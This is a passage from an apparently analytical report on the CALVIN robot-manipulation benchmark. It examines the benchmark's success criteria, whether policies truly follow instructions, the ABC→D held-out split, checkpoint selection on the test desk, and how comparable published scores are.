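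Half a second is a small part of the twelve seconds available, but nothing indicates to the policy that it has to wait. It may lift the block correctly and immediately start to put it down, as people often do in play. The labelled clips show at most about a second after a subtask is completed, so the longer the required hold, the more it would test behaviour missing from the policy's training examples for that instruction. A short hold seems reasonable for lifting and stacking, where stability is part of the result. It would do little for the sliding door, which tends to stay where the robot leaves it.

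One task in ManiSkill's *Table-Top 2 Finger Gripper Tasks* deals with the problem by requiring the robot to be nearly motionless, as well as the object to be within 2.5 cm of a goal position. In CALVIN, requiring the robot to be still would fail policies that move smoothly from one movement into the next, which is one of the skills the chains are meant to test.

Checks on contact and route would catch more accidents but also reject more legitimate solutions. For example, requiring the fingers to hold the handle makes sense for opening the drawer but not for closing it, since pushing with the back of the hand works just as well. A limit on force would be easier to defend because it doesn't prescribe a method, but researchers would still have to choose the limit, and simulated contact forces can differ from those on a real desk.

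Even restoring a rule from the original paper could create false failures. Under one rule, now disabled, the gripper may not be touching the block when a lift begins. One of the paper's sample chains includes "push the blue block" followed by "pick up the blue block". The push can pass while the fingers are still on the block, and the lift would then fail under the paper's rule, however well the robot did it. Mees and colleagues may have dropped the rule for this reason, but their changelog doesn't explain the change.

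Requests that are already satisfied need a different remedy, a goal-state test, which checks whether the drawer is open rather than how far it has moved. In ARNOLD, another simulated benchmark, the drawer and cabinet tasks specify a goal position for the joint, and the pick-up task specifies a height above the ground. In CALVIN, goal states would suit the eight subtasks that involve the drawer, the door and the lights, but not the twelve that involve pushing or rotating a block, because directions like "to the right" are relative to where the block started.

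A goal-state test would also give credit for doing nothing. If the robot had already switched on the bulb by accident, "turn on light bulb" would pass at once. The program could skip instructions that were already satisfied without scoring them, but then some chains would have fewer than five scored instructions. Goal states would also be unsuitable for labelling play data, since every clip that ended with an open drawer would match "open drawer". CALVIN would therefore need separate definitions for labels and scores.

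Any of these changes would make new scores incomparable with old ones, as CALVIN's earlier changes to its criteria and starting scenes did. A longer hold, for example, changes where the arm is when the next instruction arrives, so it also affects later subtasks. Researchers can't convert an old average length to the new rules, so they would have to test the old policies again.

Researchers can deal with accidental and momentary successes with less work by leaving the official score as it is and checking the passes afterwards. They can do this by replaying saved actions, as in the audit of collateral changes. To test whether a success holds, they can replay a chain up to the pass, let the policy continue with the same instruction for another half second, and report how many passes still hold as a second figure. Missed successes are harder to study this way because the standard run stops at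 the failure. Someone would have to accept the attempt by hand and run the rest of the chain to find out how many more subtasks the policy could have completed.

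## Whether a completed subtask shows that the instruction was understood

Suppose the instruction is "pull the handle to open the drawer" and the robot opens the drawer. The policy may have connected the words with the handle and the drawer. It may also have treated the whole sentence as a label for one of 34 familiar movements, or ignored it and opened the drawer because people often did so in the training data. The oracle returns the same result in all three cases. Telling them apart requires scenes where several subtasks are possible and instructions that differ from the usual ones.

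### What a policy could score without the instruction

Most CALVIN scenes allow many subtasks. If the drawer is closed, the door is on the right, both lights are off and the three blocks lie on the table with room around them, the robot could do 19 of the 34 subtasks. It could open the drawer, move the door, turn on either light, lift any block, or push or rotate any block in either direction.

A policy that ignored the instruction and picked one of these subtasks at random would be right about 5% of the time. It would do better than that because the oracle doesn't penalize it for completing the wrong subtask first. Each subtask takes a little over two seconds, so the policy could try about five before time ran out, which gives it roughly a one in four chance. Five successes in a row would happen in about one chain in a thousand. An average length above 4 therefore shows that the policy uses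 the instruction in some way.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, propose a measure of this protection, which they call scene entropy. It is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which task a training example shows when only the scene is known:

H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s),

where p(s) is the share of training examples with scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those that show task t. If n tasks are equally common in every scene, H is log₂ n. Guo and colleagues calculate 3.78 bits for their own benchmark but only 0.88 bits for LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. That is less than the uncertainty between two equally likely tasks, so a policy can often tell from the picture what to do.

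In the CALVIN scene above, the uncertainty about the next instruction would be about 4.2 bits if the 19 subtasks were equally common. It is much lower once the robot is holding a block, because the next instruction is then usually to put the block in the cabinet, put it in the drawer or stack it. If these three options are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1.6 bits. If the drawer is closed, two options remain, which gives 1 bit, and the robot may be able to try both in twelve seconds.

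### Instructions that leave the block open

Five of the 26 block subtasks don't specify a colour: placing a block in the cabinet, placing one in the drawer, pushing one into the drawer, stacking and unstacking. In the placing subtasks, the robot places whatever block it is holding, and "stack blocks on top of each other" doesn't specify which block to move or where to put it. A policy that couldn't tell the blocks apart would do as well on these instructions as one that could.

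A policy that couldn't connect colour words with blocks would lose nothing on the eight drawer, door and light subtasks. Those subtasks make up about 39% of the instructions that a strong policy receives, and "place in slider", stacking and unstacking add about 13%. More than half of the instructions therefore don't test whether the policy can make that connection. Some of the others test it only weakly. For example, if the red block is the only one in the cabinet, a policy told to "lift the red block from the sliding cabinet" can identify the block from its location alone.

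### New sentences for the same 34 subtasks

CALVIN's test sentences don't occur in the training data, but they often resemble sentences that do. *Unleashing Large-Scale Video Generative Pre-training for Visual Robot Manipulation* (Wu, Jing and colleagues, 2023) lists several of the test sentences, including "pull the handle to open the drawer" and "grasp and lift the blue block". The sentences that Mees and colleagues collected include "grasp the handle of the drawer and open it" and "pick up the red block". A policy could do well by matching each new sentence to the closest familiar one.

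The evaluation seems to use one fixed sentence for each subtask. This is unconfirmed without the contents of the benchmark's validation annotation file, but two details are consistent with it. First, several of the original sentences that Wu and colleagues list also appear word for word as captions to their test runs. Second, Mees and colleagues report collecting over 400 sentences. The training list contains 389 of them, and one test sentence for each of the 34 subtasks would bring the total to 423.

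If so, the 5,000 instructions in the chains repeat just 34 sentences, and a strong policy receives the one for opening the drawer around 340 times. The 1,000 chains vary the order of the subtasks and the state of the scene, but use nearly the same language throughout. Researchers who pick the highest-scoring checkpoint also pick the one that happens to handle those 34 sentences best.

Mees and colleagues describe CALVIN's instructions as "unconstrained" language. The word fits how people wrote the sentences better than it fits the test, in which every sentence stands for one of 34 known subtasks. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) still describe the test broadly in *From Abstraction to Instantiation*, saying that the chains probe "generalization to novel linguistic paraphrases". This is true, but the test may use only one paraphrase per subtask.

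Improvements on newly worded instructions can also have causes other than better understanding of the wording. *DISCO* (2024), which introduces a language-guided policy, reports gains on pushing blocks left and right, and notes that the instruction was not in the dataset and that the policy must understand which direction to push. But the training clips show pushes in both directions, paired with other sentences, so a policy that had only become better at pushing would also score higher.

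### Confusing red and blue

Mees and colleagues trace their 2021 baseline's confusion of red and blue blocks to its sentence embeddings, though they don't report how often it happened. A language model called MiniLM turns each instruction into 384 numbers, and instructions that differ only in the words "red" and "blue" get similar numbers. The policy therefore receives almost the same instruction input whether it should reach for the red block or the blue one.

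They suggested training the language model along with the policy, or adding a training objective that aligns language with images. Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022) followed up on the second idea in *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*. Their policy, HULC, learns to match each instruction with the video of the movement it describes and not with other videos. HULC scored far higher than the baseline, but its design also differed in several other ways, so the overall score doesn't show how much the alignment helped with colours.

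Success rates for individual subtasks give a better indication. Wu and colleagues' GR-1 policy lifted the red block from the table in 97.7% of attempts, the blue one in 97.1% and the pink one in 94.1%. These rates make it unlikely that GR-1 often confused the colours, although a policy that lifted the wrong block first and then corrected itself would also pass.

Failures are harder to interpret because the oracle doesn't record which mistake the policy made. GR-1 succeeded in only 54% to 62% of its attempts to push a block to the right, depending on the block's colour, compared with 82% to 90% of its attempts to push one to the left. In the failed attempts, it may have chosen the wrong block, pushed in the wrong direction or stopped short. The similar rates for all three colours suggest that colour isn't the main problem.

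### Reworded instructions in 2023

Wu and colleagues also used the ABCD→D setting to test how much GR-1 depended on the usual wording of the instructions. They had GPT-4 write 50 synonymous instructions for each of the 34 subtasks and sampled from these during the evaluation. They gave the same reworded instructions to three other policies: HULC, the robot transformer RT-1, and MT-R3M, which uses a pretrained image encoder.

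| Policy | Average length, usual sentences | Average length, reworded | First instruction completed, usual sentences | First instruction completed, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR-1 | 4.21 | 2.17 | 94.9% | 76.4% |
| HULC | 3.06 | 1.82 | 88.9% | 71.5% |
| RT-1 | 2.45 | 0.86 | 84.4% | 49.4% |
| MT-R3M | 2.08 | 0.92 | 75.2% | 51.2% |

GR-1's average length fell by almost half, partly because small losses compound over a chain. Under the constant-p model, its success rate per subtask fell from about 94% to 73%. That is still a large drop, since neither the robot's task nor the scene became harder.

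But some of the new sentences were poor. For "store the grasped block in the sliding cabinet", GPT-4 produced "Hide the item gripped in sliding stash", which might confuse a person too. Another was "press the switch to turn on the glowing LED", but in CALVIN a button controls the LED and the switch controls the light bulb. A policy that went to the switch would fail despite following part of the sentence. The published examples are too few to show how much of the drop comes from such errors.

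Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Foundation Models as Effective Robot Imitators*, used the same method on the RoboFlamingo policy, with 50 GPT-4 synonyms per subtask. RoboFlamingo did better than the policies they compared it with, but its success on later subtasks fell more sharply than HULC's. They suggest this is because RoboFlamingo takes in the instruction word by word, whereas HULC uses a frozen model to embed the whole sentence, which gives synonymous sentences more similar embeddings. When they froze RoboFlamingo's word embeddings during training, the drop became smaller.

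This explanation points to a trade-off with the colour problem. An embedding should put "pick up the red block" close to "grasp and raise the red block" but not close to "pick up the blue block". An embedding that puts all three close together could still do well on a test with only synonyms.

The policies in these experiments are now three years old, and many newer ones build on stronger vision-language models, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how a current VLA would perform.

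### Blank instructions and rearranged objects

In 2026, Guo and colleagues tested newer policies on RoboFollow instead of CALVIN. They fine-tuned nine models on scenes in which the same objects allowed several tasks. They then swapped the positions of objects, recombined familiar words into new instructions, or did both. Their intent score measures whether the policy goes for the right object, place or action, even if it then fumbles the movement. The table shows this score for two VLAs, π0 and its successor π0.5, in two groups of tasks.

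| Policy and tasks | As in training | Objects swapped | Words recombined | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, spatial relations | 98.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 15.7% |
| π0.5, spatial relations | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| π0, colour, size and shape | 95.6% | 77.5% | 36.3% | 35.2% |
| π0.5, colour, size and shape | 100.0% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| π0.5 with empty instructions, colour, size and shape | 16.6% | 18.5% | 23.1% | 19.3% |

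π0.5 clearly used familiar instructions, because its score fell from 100% to 16.6% without them. But when an instruction combined familiar attributes in a new way, it scored 32.4%, only nine points more than with no instruction. It had learned which actions went with particular sentences much better than it had learned what the individual words meant.

A stronger language model did not fix this. Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the objects in these scenes, but the intent score of a policy that Guo and colleagues built on it fell from 67.9% in the training arrangement to 6.3% after they swapped the objects.

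These results don't transfer directly to CALVIN. RoboFollow provides 50 demonstrations per task, while CALVIN has several hundred labelled clips for the average subtask and about eleven sentences for each. More varied wording helped in some RoboFollow tests. Going from one sentence per task to five made no consistent difference when only the words were recombined, but it raised π0.5's score from 72.8% to 79.0% with swapped objects and from 41.5% to 53.0% with both changes.

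CALVIN's standard test doesn't include recombined instructions. Its labels cover every pairing of colour and movement that the test uses, so a policy can treat "rotate pink block left" as a separate command without knowing what "pink" or "left" means in other instructions. This may be one reason why training methods meant to make policies follow instructions more closely make little difference to the score. *CounterAlign* uses counterfactual supervision, which teaches a policy about alternatives to the recorded example, and raises the average length on ABC→D from 3.93 to 4.03, a difference small enough that it could be chance. *CounterAlign* attributes the strong score without its method to CALVIN's plentiful data, about 41,800 steps per task compared with 6,800 in LIBERO. The amount of data and the coverage of the labels could both contribute.

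### What a policy should do when the instruction changes

Four changes to CALVIN's instructions would help to separate the possible explanations for a high score.

| Change | Result that would indicate instruction-following |
|---|---|
| Leave the instruction blank | Success falls to about the level of guessing |
| Keep the scene but name another block or direction | The policy does what the new instruction asks, without first doing what the old one asked |
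| Reword the instruction, with people checking the sentences | Success stays about the same |
| Ask for a pairing of colour and movement left out of the labelled training data | Success stays close to that for familiar pairings |

Giving the policy an empty instruction is the easiest test to run but the least conclusive. A policy that has never received an empty instruction may behave oddly when it gets one, and a low score would then be weak evidence of how it uses real sentences. Swapping one familiar instruction for another avoids this problem.

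For the swapped test, researchers could run the policy twice from the same simulator state, with the arm in its neutral pose, asking it to lift the red block in one run and the blue block in the other. The policy should get credit only if it succeeds both times. A policy that always lifts the red block would pass half of the single attempts but none of the pairs. Each attempt should also end as soon as the policy completes any subtask, so that it can't try one block after another until it finds the right one. The software for this test could build on CALVIN-MAX, which can already change instructions during a chain.

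Contradictory instructions, such as "put the grasped object in the drawer" when the gripper is empty, are a different kind of test. The sensible response might be to do nothing or ask for clarification, but CALVIN's training data has no examples of either, and the oracle cannot reward either. A policy that picked up a block and put it in the drawer might even be doing what the user wanted.

A policy that passes the swapped and reworded tests can be said to follow instructions for CALVIN's 34 subtasks. Only the test with unfamiliar pairings would show whether the policy understands the words well enough to use them in a new combination. That test requires retraining the policy with some labels removed.

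## What the ABC→D split holds out and what it does not

ABC→D is the only one of CALVIN's three standard tests that leaves a whole desk out of training. A policy learns from play data recorded in environments A, B and C, then attempts the 1,000 chains in environment D. Mees and colleagues defined all three splits, and each tests the policy in D. None of them leaves a pairing of colour and movement out of training.

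| Split | Name in the paper | Play data | Test desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| D→D | Single Environment | About 6 hours | The only desk in the training data |
| ABCD→D | Multi Environment | About 24 hours | One of four desks in the training data |
| ABC→D | Zero-Shot Multi Environment | About 18 hours | A desk absent from the training data |

In ABCD→D, a policy could open the drawer by recognizing D from its textures and reaching for the spot where D's handle was in every recording. In ABC→D, it has no recordings of D, so it has to find the handle in the camera image. For this reason, Ma and colleagues point out that their ABCD→D run does not test transfer to an unseen environment.

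### What changes in D and what stays the same

| Different in each environment | The same in all four |
|---|---|
| Textures | Positions of the desk, the robot and the fixed camera |
| Positions of the sliding door and the drawer | The three blocks |
| Positions of the button and the switch | The 34 subtasks and the tests for them |
| | The physics engine |

Mees and colleagues note that "all elements of the scene were present in different locations in the training environments". A policy trained on A, B and C has therefore already opened drawers and pressed buttons like those in D. The camera and robot are also in the same positions as in training, so a handle at a given place in the image is in roughly the same direction from the arm. In a real kitchen, the robot would probably also see the drawer from a new angle.

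Descriptions of the split vary. *VLM4VLA* (2026), which compares vision-language models as a basis for robot policies, describes the environments as differing primarily in colour. Mees and colleagues say the fixtures also move, and *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes the same fixtures at different positions in A, B and C. If only the colours changed, a policy that recognized the drawer could repeat a memorized movement, but if the drawer has moved, the arm has to take a different path.

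The scene configuration files set the fixtures' positions, but the paper doesn't give the distances between them. Those distances would show whether D's drawer is between two training positions or outside their range. A policy can often handle an intermediate position by blending movements it has learned, while a position outside the range is usually harder. The textures may also be less new than they seem. CALVIN's folders for the four desks each contain nine wood textures with the same file names, though the names don't show which texture each desk uses.

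In March 2023, a user reported in the repository's *Issues* that the configuration files had switched the coordinates of the red and pink blocks in scene A, and of the red and blue blocks in scene C. RLinf's *RL with CALVIN Benchmark*, a guide to reinforcement learning on CALVIN, provides corrected files for scenes A, B and C. Researchers who restore recorded states or run tests in those scenes should check which version they have, because a test for the red block might otherwise start with the blocks in the wrong places.

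D doesn't look exactly the same on every computer. In the README, Mees and colleagues warn that the textures change slightly depending on whether the graphics card or the main processor renders the scene.

The test sentences are new in all three splits. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists instructions among the things that change in ABC→D, but that change is not specific to this split. The settings of a FLOWER training run, published by the Hugging Face user mbreuss (2025) in *flower_calvin_d / training.log*, confirm that the test uses one fixed sentence per subtask, at least for that run.

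The same settings require 12 cm of movement for the drawer and 15 cm for the sliding door, compared with 10 and 12 cm in the paper. Both tests measure only movement, so they work wherever the drawer and door are on the desk.

### The 2021 baseline in all three splits

Mees and colleagues trained their baseline, a version of Lynch and Sermanet's multi-context imitation learning (MCIL), on each split with four combinations of sensors. Each average length below is the sum of the paper's five prefix rates.

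| What the policy receives | Average length, D→D | ABCD→D | ABC→D | Single subtasks, D→D | ABCD→D | ABC→D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 53.9% | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| Both cameras | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 51.8% | 49.7% | 38.0% |
| Fixed camera and tactile sensor | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 54.2% | 47.9% | 43.7% |
| Both cameras, with depth | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 46.1% | 40.7% | 30.8% |

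Leaving D out of training lowered the average length in three of the four rows. In the fourth, the policy did better without D, likely because of differences between training runs or trouble combining data from several desks.

The drop from D→D to ABCD→D is more surprising. The policy trained on the same six hours of data from D plus eighteen from the other desks, yet its average length fell in every row. The drop is small enough to be chance with both cameras, but with only the fixed camera the average length fell by more than half. Mees and colleagues suggest that simply pooling data from different environments can make learning less reliable. They also used the same training settings for every split and did not artificially vary the training images, though doing so might have made the policy less sensitive to textures.

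Faulty labels may also have contributed to the drop. Mees and colleagues later reported wrong language annotations in the ABC and ABCD datasets, and the fix is dated September 2022, four months after a journal accepted the paper. If they trained the baseline on the faulty files, part of the drop is due to the labels rather than to new desks. The changelog doesn't record whether they did.

Mees and colleagues recommended focusing more on depth images for transfer, since a new texture doesn't change an object's shape. But in their own ABC→D results, adding depth to both cameras lowered the average length from 0.32 to 0.22. They had simply stacked the depth values on top of the colour channels, so this result is weak evidence about better ways of using depth.

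Some of the rates in the paper don't fit its stated total of 1,000 chains. Both 0.08% and 0.17% appear several times, but a rate over 1,000 chains must be a multiple of 0.1%. If 0.08% stands for one chain and 0.17% for two, the total was between 1,177 and 1,212. A run of 1,200 chains would fit, as would an average over several runs with a suitable combined total. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. It hardly affects the average lengths, but the baseline's results for five instructions in a row mean little, because the best of them, 0.08%, probably represents a single chain.

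### How much a policy gains from training in D

Comparing a model's ABCD→D and ABC→D scores gives a rough measure of how much it depends on having seen the test desk. The table shows published scores for four models, with the failure rate per subtask calculated from each score under the constant-p model.

| Policy | ABCD→D | ABC→D | Gap | Failure rate, ABCD→D | Failure rate, ABC→D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
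| RoboFlamingo | 4.09 | 2.48 | 1.61 | 6.6% | 22.5% |
| GR-1 | 4.21 | 3.06 | 1.15 | 5.7% | 15.9% |
| MoDE | 4.39 | 4.01 | 0.38 | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| Chain of World | 4.473 | 4.211 | 0.262 | 3.7% | 5.7% |

The gap between scores with and without D in the training data shrinks from 1.61 subtasks for RoboFlamingo to 0.26 for Chain of World. Part of this is a ceiling effect, because the maximum score is 5 and two scores near it must be close together. But the ceiling can't explain all of it, since removing D made RoboFlamingo fail about 3.4 times as often per subtask and Chain of World only about 1.5 times as often. If Chain of World had depended on D as much as RoboFlamingo did, it would have scored about 3.4 on ABC→D instead of 4.2.

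The newer models may be better at learning from A, B and C how to find a handle. Their pretraining data may also include many more desks and drawers, which would make D less unusual for them. The difference matters because a policy that relies on pretraining could still do badly with furniture its pretraining data doesn't cover. The table can't separate the two explanations because the four models differ in too many ways.

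FLOWER allows a closer comparison because its developers trained it both with and without other robot data. Pretraining on that data narrowed the gap from 0.18 to 0.14 according to the printed averages, but widened it from 0.22 to 0.25 according to the sums of the prefix rates, which don't match those averages. Either way, the change is too small to show that pretraining made FLOWER less dependent on D.

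*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* looks at the training method instead. Because A, B and C have their fixtures in different places, the same instruction requires different movements in each. The paper's experiments, all with the VLA π0.5 on ABC→D, include training on pairs of demonstrations that share an instruction but come from different scenes. Such pairs presumably make it harder for the policy to link an instruction with one fixed movement. Other versions of the training added artificial demonstrations. To make these, a program mirrored the whole table or shifted some of the fixtures or blocks, replayed the recorded movement and kept only the replays that passed CALVIN's success check.

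The paper reports that pairing the original demonstrations was enough to improve performance, without adding artificial ones. But the two approaches are hard to compare fairly, because with the same amount of computation, training covered the original data about 1.5 times but only about a quarter of the enlarged set. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The gap between ABCD→D and ABC→D also reflects the amount of data. ABCD→D has 24 hours of play, a third more than the 18 in ABC→D, and a policy might improve with six more hours from any desk. A fairer comparison would use 18 hours for both, with 4.5 hours from each of the four desks in ABCD→D and six from each of the three in ABC→D.

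A larger and more varied dataset can outweigh the advantage of training on the test desk. The pretrained FLOWER scored 4.53 on ABC→D and 4.35 on D→D, so eighteen hours of data from three other desks helped it more than six hours from D. Mees and colleagues called ABC→D the hardest of the three splits, but that does not hold for FLOWER.

Some papers, such as *Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning with Base Skill Priors under Unstructured Data* (2023), report only D→D and ABC→D scores. The difference between the two is a poor measure of transfer, because ABC→D leaves the test desk out of training but provides three times as much training data.

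### One test desk, used many times

CALVIN has four environments, and any of them could be held out. Mees and colleagues chose D, and no study seems to have published results with A, B or C held out. Running 1,000 chains makes a score in D more precise but does not measure how much the score would change in another environment. If D resembles one of the training environments, ABC→D makes transfer look easier than it is. Holding out each environment in turn would show how much the choice matters, though researchers would have to train four policies instead of one.

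D also influences which policies researchers report. The FLOWER log that mbreuss published is from an ABC→D run, although its folder name mentions only D. The program ran the 1,000 chains in D six times during training, and the average lengths were 3.91, 4.21, 4.00, 4.32, 4.36 and 4.29. Its settings make it save the version of the model with the highest average, which was the fifth and scored 0.075 higher than the last.

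This policy never trained on images from D, but its developers used its scores in D to choose which version to keep. Ge and colleagues did much the same when they picked their best checkpoint. Within one run, this inflates the reported score modestly. If six versions were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard error of 0.04, the best score would be about 0.05 too high on average. Researchers may also use scores in D to choose the model's design and training settings, and over several years those choices can favour methods that happen to suit this one desk.

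CALVIN's official training code can run evaluations during training, which makes it easy to choose the checkpoint that scores best in D. By default, though, the official evaluation script loads the last checkpoint. To select a checkpoint without using D, researchers could train on A and B, choose the settings and the length of training by testing in C, then retrain on all three and test once in D. They would need the corrected scene file for C.

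Reinforcement learning raises a more serious problem, because a policy can practise in the test environment. RLinf's guide takes models whose names refer to ABC→D training and shows how to improve them through trial and error in D. This raised π0.5's average length from 3.838 to 4.717 on what the guide calls the CALVIN D task. The new score doesn't measure performance at an unseen desk, even if all the original demonstrations came from A, B and C. A newer version of the guide has separate recipes for D→D, ABC→D and ABCD→D, and defines ABC→D as training in A, B and C and testing in D. For a policy improved by reinforcement learning, readers need to know where it practised as well as where the demonstrations came from.

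### New positions, but no new tasks or objects

Every subtask and type of object in D also appears in A, B and C. *Physical AI* contrasts CALVIN with VIMA-Bench, a set of manipulation tasks with four levels of generalization. In order, the levels test new placements, new combinations, unseen objects and textures, and unseen tasks, for which VIMA-Bench holds out 4 of its 17 tasks. ABC→D combines new placements with new textures. A high score on it doesn't show that a policy could handle a cup or a hinged door, because neither is in the test.

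Even the new placements are limited, because the blocks start the standard test in fixed poses. When Jiang and colleagues varied those poses, GR-1's score fell by 0.75 subtasks, about two thirds of the 1.15-subtask gap between its published ABCD→D and ABC→D scores. That study and CALVIN-MAX both test how well a policy copes with changes to D, but neither replaces D with another held-out desk.

The artificial demonstrations in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* suggest a way to create more test desks without collecting new play data. A program could mirror D or move its drawer and switch by different amounts, and researchers could run the same policy in every version. For a mirrored desk, the program would also have to regenerate the starting scenes and check that the robot can reach everything. Moving one fixture at a time would show how far it can be from its training positions before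 the policy starts to fail.

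## How far reported progress on ABC→D can be compared

The best published average length on ABC→D rose from about 3 in 2023 to 4.75 by early 2026, a rise far larger than sampling error. But researchers used different cameras, training data and rules for choosing a checkpoint, so a small difference between two scores may come from something other than the methods their papers propose.

### The published scores

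| First published | Policy | Average length on ABC→D |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Best version of the original baseline | 0.32 |
| 2023 | RoboFlamingo | 2.48 |
| 2023 | SuSIE | 2.69 |
| 2023 | GR-1 | 3.06 |
| 2024 | 3D Diffuser Actor | 3.35 |
| 2024 | MoDE | 4.01 |
| 2024 | GR-MG | 4.04 |
| 2024 | RoboVLMs | 4.25 |
| 2024 | Seer-Large | 4.28 |
| 2024 | VPP | 4.29 |
| 2025 | UniVLA (Wang and colleagues) | 4.41 |
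| 2025 | FLOWER | 4.53 |
| February 2026 | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.75 |
| March 2026 | MMaDA-VLA | 4.78 |

The MMaDA-VLA score comes from Jiang and colleagues, who listed it in June 2026 as the best reported result without reinforcement learning. The scores from RoboFlamingo to Xiaomi-Robotics-0 come from the *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* paper. Those for FLOWER and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 match the papers that introduced the models, while the others are second-hand.

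Scores can change as researchers copy them from paper to paper. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* gives the previous best as 4.54 in its introduction and 4.53 in its table, while FLOWER's own prefix rates add up to 4.49. The discrepancy for a policy called MDT is more serious. Jiang and colleagues list its score of 4.52 as the best result on D→D, but the Xiaomi table lists that score under ABCD→D. If the Xiaomi table is right, the best D→D score is lower than Jiang and colleagues report.

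The number of chains behind a score isn't always clear. SuSIE's five prefix rates are all whole percentages (87, 69, 49, 38 and 26). Exact rates from 1,000 chains would almost never all be whole numbers, so either the rates were rounded or the test used fewer chains. With 100 chains, the margin on SuSIE's score would be about ±0.35, enough to put its lead over RoboFlamingo in doubt. *CEED-VLA* used 500 rollouts, and some of the original baseline's rates don't fit the 1,000 chains its paper describes.

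### How 4.02 can be the state of the art

*Action Intent as a Bridge* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) claimed a new state of the art on ABC→D with an average length of 4.02. Seven policies in the Xiaomi table, which appeared nine months earlier, score higher.

The claim depends on a narrower comparison of nine policies that, according to the table's caption, all receive only third-person colour images and the instruction. The closest competitor, UniVLA, scores 3.80. The lead of 0.22 is larger than the roughly ±0.14 that sampling of chains would explain.

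A separate ranking for policies with one camera makes sense, because a gripper camera gives a close view of the fingers and the object. But it is unconfirmed whether all nine policies belong in it. The rates for RoboFlamingo, SuSIE and GR-1 are identical to those in the Xiaomi table, so Xia and colleagues evidently copied them instead of retraining the policies with one camera. The caption is correct only if the original policies also used just one camera. For their own policy, Xia and colleagues list only images and language as inputs in the section on CALVIN, but their general equation for the action decoder also includes the robot's state.

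Two models share the name UniVLA, which causes further confusion. The one that scores 3.80 is by Bu and colleagues (2025), who train it on latent actions, compact descriptions of movement extracted from video. The Xiaomi paper cites a different source for the one that scores 4.41 in its table. That model is almost certainly *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model*, by Wang and colleagues, which Mees and colleagues include in their list of models that beat the baseline. A reader who mistook the two for one model could wrongly conclude that a second camera or better training raised its score by 0.61.

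### Inputs, training data and model size

The next table compares three policies tested on ABC→D. The first is a deliberately simple policy that Jiang and colleagues built to see how high a small model could score.

| | Probe by Jiang and colleagues | Policy by Xia and colleagues | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 3.24 | 4.02 | 4.75 |
| Parameters | 0.09 billion | 7 billion in the vision-language model | 4.7 billion |
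| Cameras | Fixed and gripper | Fixed | Unconfirmed |
| Robot state as input | Apparently not | Unclear | Yes |
| Pretraining | Images | Human videos and robot recordings | Robot recordings, images and text |

The scores don't follow model size, since the 4.7-billion-parameter model scores well above the 7-billion-parameter one. Pretraining data varies even more than model size. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* lists about 200 million time steps of robot data and more than 80 million samples of images with text. CALVIN's recordings from environments A, B and C contain about 1.8 million time steps, so the model was pretrained on roughly 110 times as much robot data. ABC→D restricts which CALVIN recordings a policy may use, but researchers add data from elsewhere.

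Even two policies trained on the same movements may have learned from different sentences. Mees and colleagues provide a script that encodes the instructions with a larger language model and can also give each labelled clip a new sentence for the same subtask.

To find out how much one of these differences matters, researchers have to change it while keeping the rest of the policy the same. A few results come close to this.

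| Change | Policy and split | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on other robot data | FLOWER, ABC→D | 4.44 | 4.53 |
| Adding the gripper camera | Original baseline, ABC→D | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Choosing the best checkpoint instead of the last | Probe, ABC→D | 3.149 | 3.242 |
| Adding a module that predicts the near future | π0.5, D→D | 0.580 | 0.725 |

Robot pretraining raised FLOWER's reported average by 0.09, and the choice of checkpoint raised the probe's average by about as much. A paper that attributes a gain of this size to pretraining therefore needs to show that checkpoints were chosen in the same way for the models with and without pretraining.

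The camera result is hard to apply to newer policies because the baseline completed very few subtasks, and in D→D the gripper camera lowered the baseline's score. The effects on recent ABC→D scores of using robot state and of predicting several actions at once remain unconfirmed.

The same is true of unlabelled play data, though the probe suggests how it might help. Jiang and colleagues observe that many labelled clips start partway through a movement, for example with the gripper already above the block. The unlabelled recordings show the gripper approaching the block many more times, so a policy that learns from them may have an advantage.

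Jiang and colleagues were surprised that the probe scored higher on ABC→D (3.242) than on D→D (3.123), and they use these missing approaches to explain it. However, ABC→D also has more training data, which may be enough to explain the difference, as it may for FLOWER.

The last row of the table, from Chen and colleagues, shows how much the amount of training matters. They trained both versions from the same π0.5 model for 10,000 steps on data from D, keeping the vision-language part fixed. Their unmodified π0.5 scored 0.580, while RLinf's guide gives 3.838 for a π0.5 trained on ABC→D, before any reinforcement learning. The training desks also differ, but FLOWER's scores on the two splits are less than 0.2 apart, so the split alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than three subtasks. Chen and colleagues describe their experiment as a low-budget comparison and warn that it does not follow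 the ABC→D leaderboard protocol. Their 0.580 is useful for judging the added module but is a poor guide to what π0.5 can do with more training.

### Changes to the benchmark since 2021

Mees and colleagues record the main changes to CALVIN in a changelog.

| Date | Change | Results it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2022 | Different starting scenes for the test | Scores from before this date |
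| 7 February 2022 | New criteria for pushing and lifting, a slightly different mix of subtasks, and a new setting for the arm | Scores from before this date, and later runs with old configuration files |
| 15 May 2022 | Faster data loading | Probably none |
| 16 September 2022 | Corrections to the language labels and scene files for ABC and ABCD | Policies trained on earlier downloads |
| 24 February 2023 | Correction to the scene file for D | Work with earlier downloads of the D dataset |

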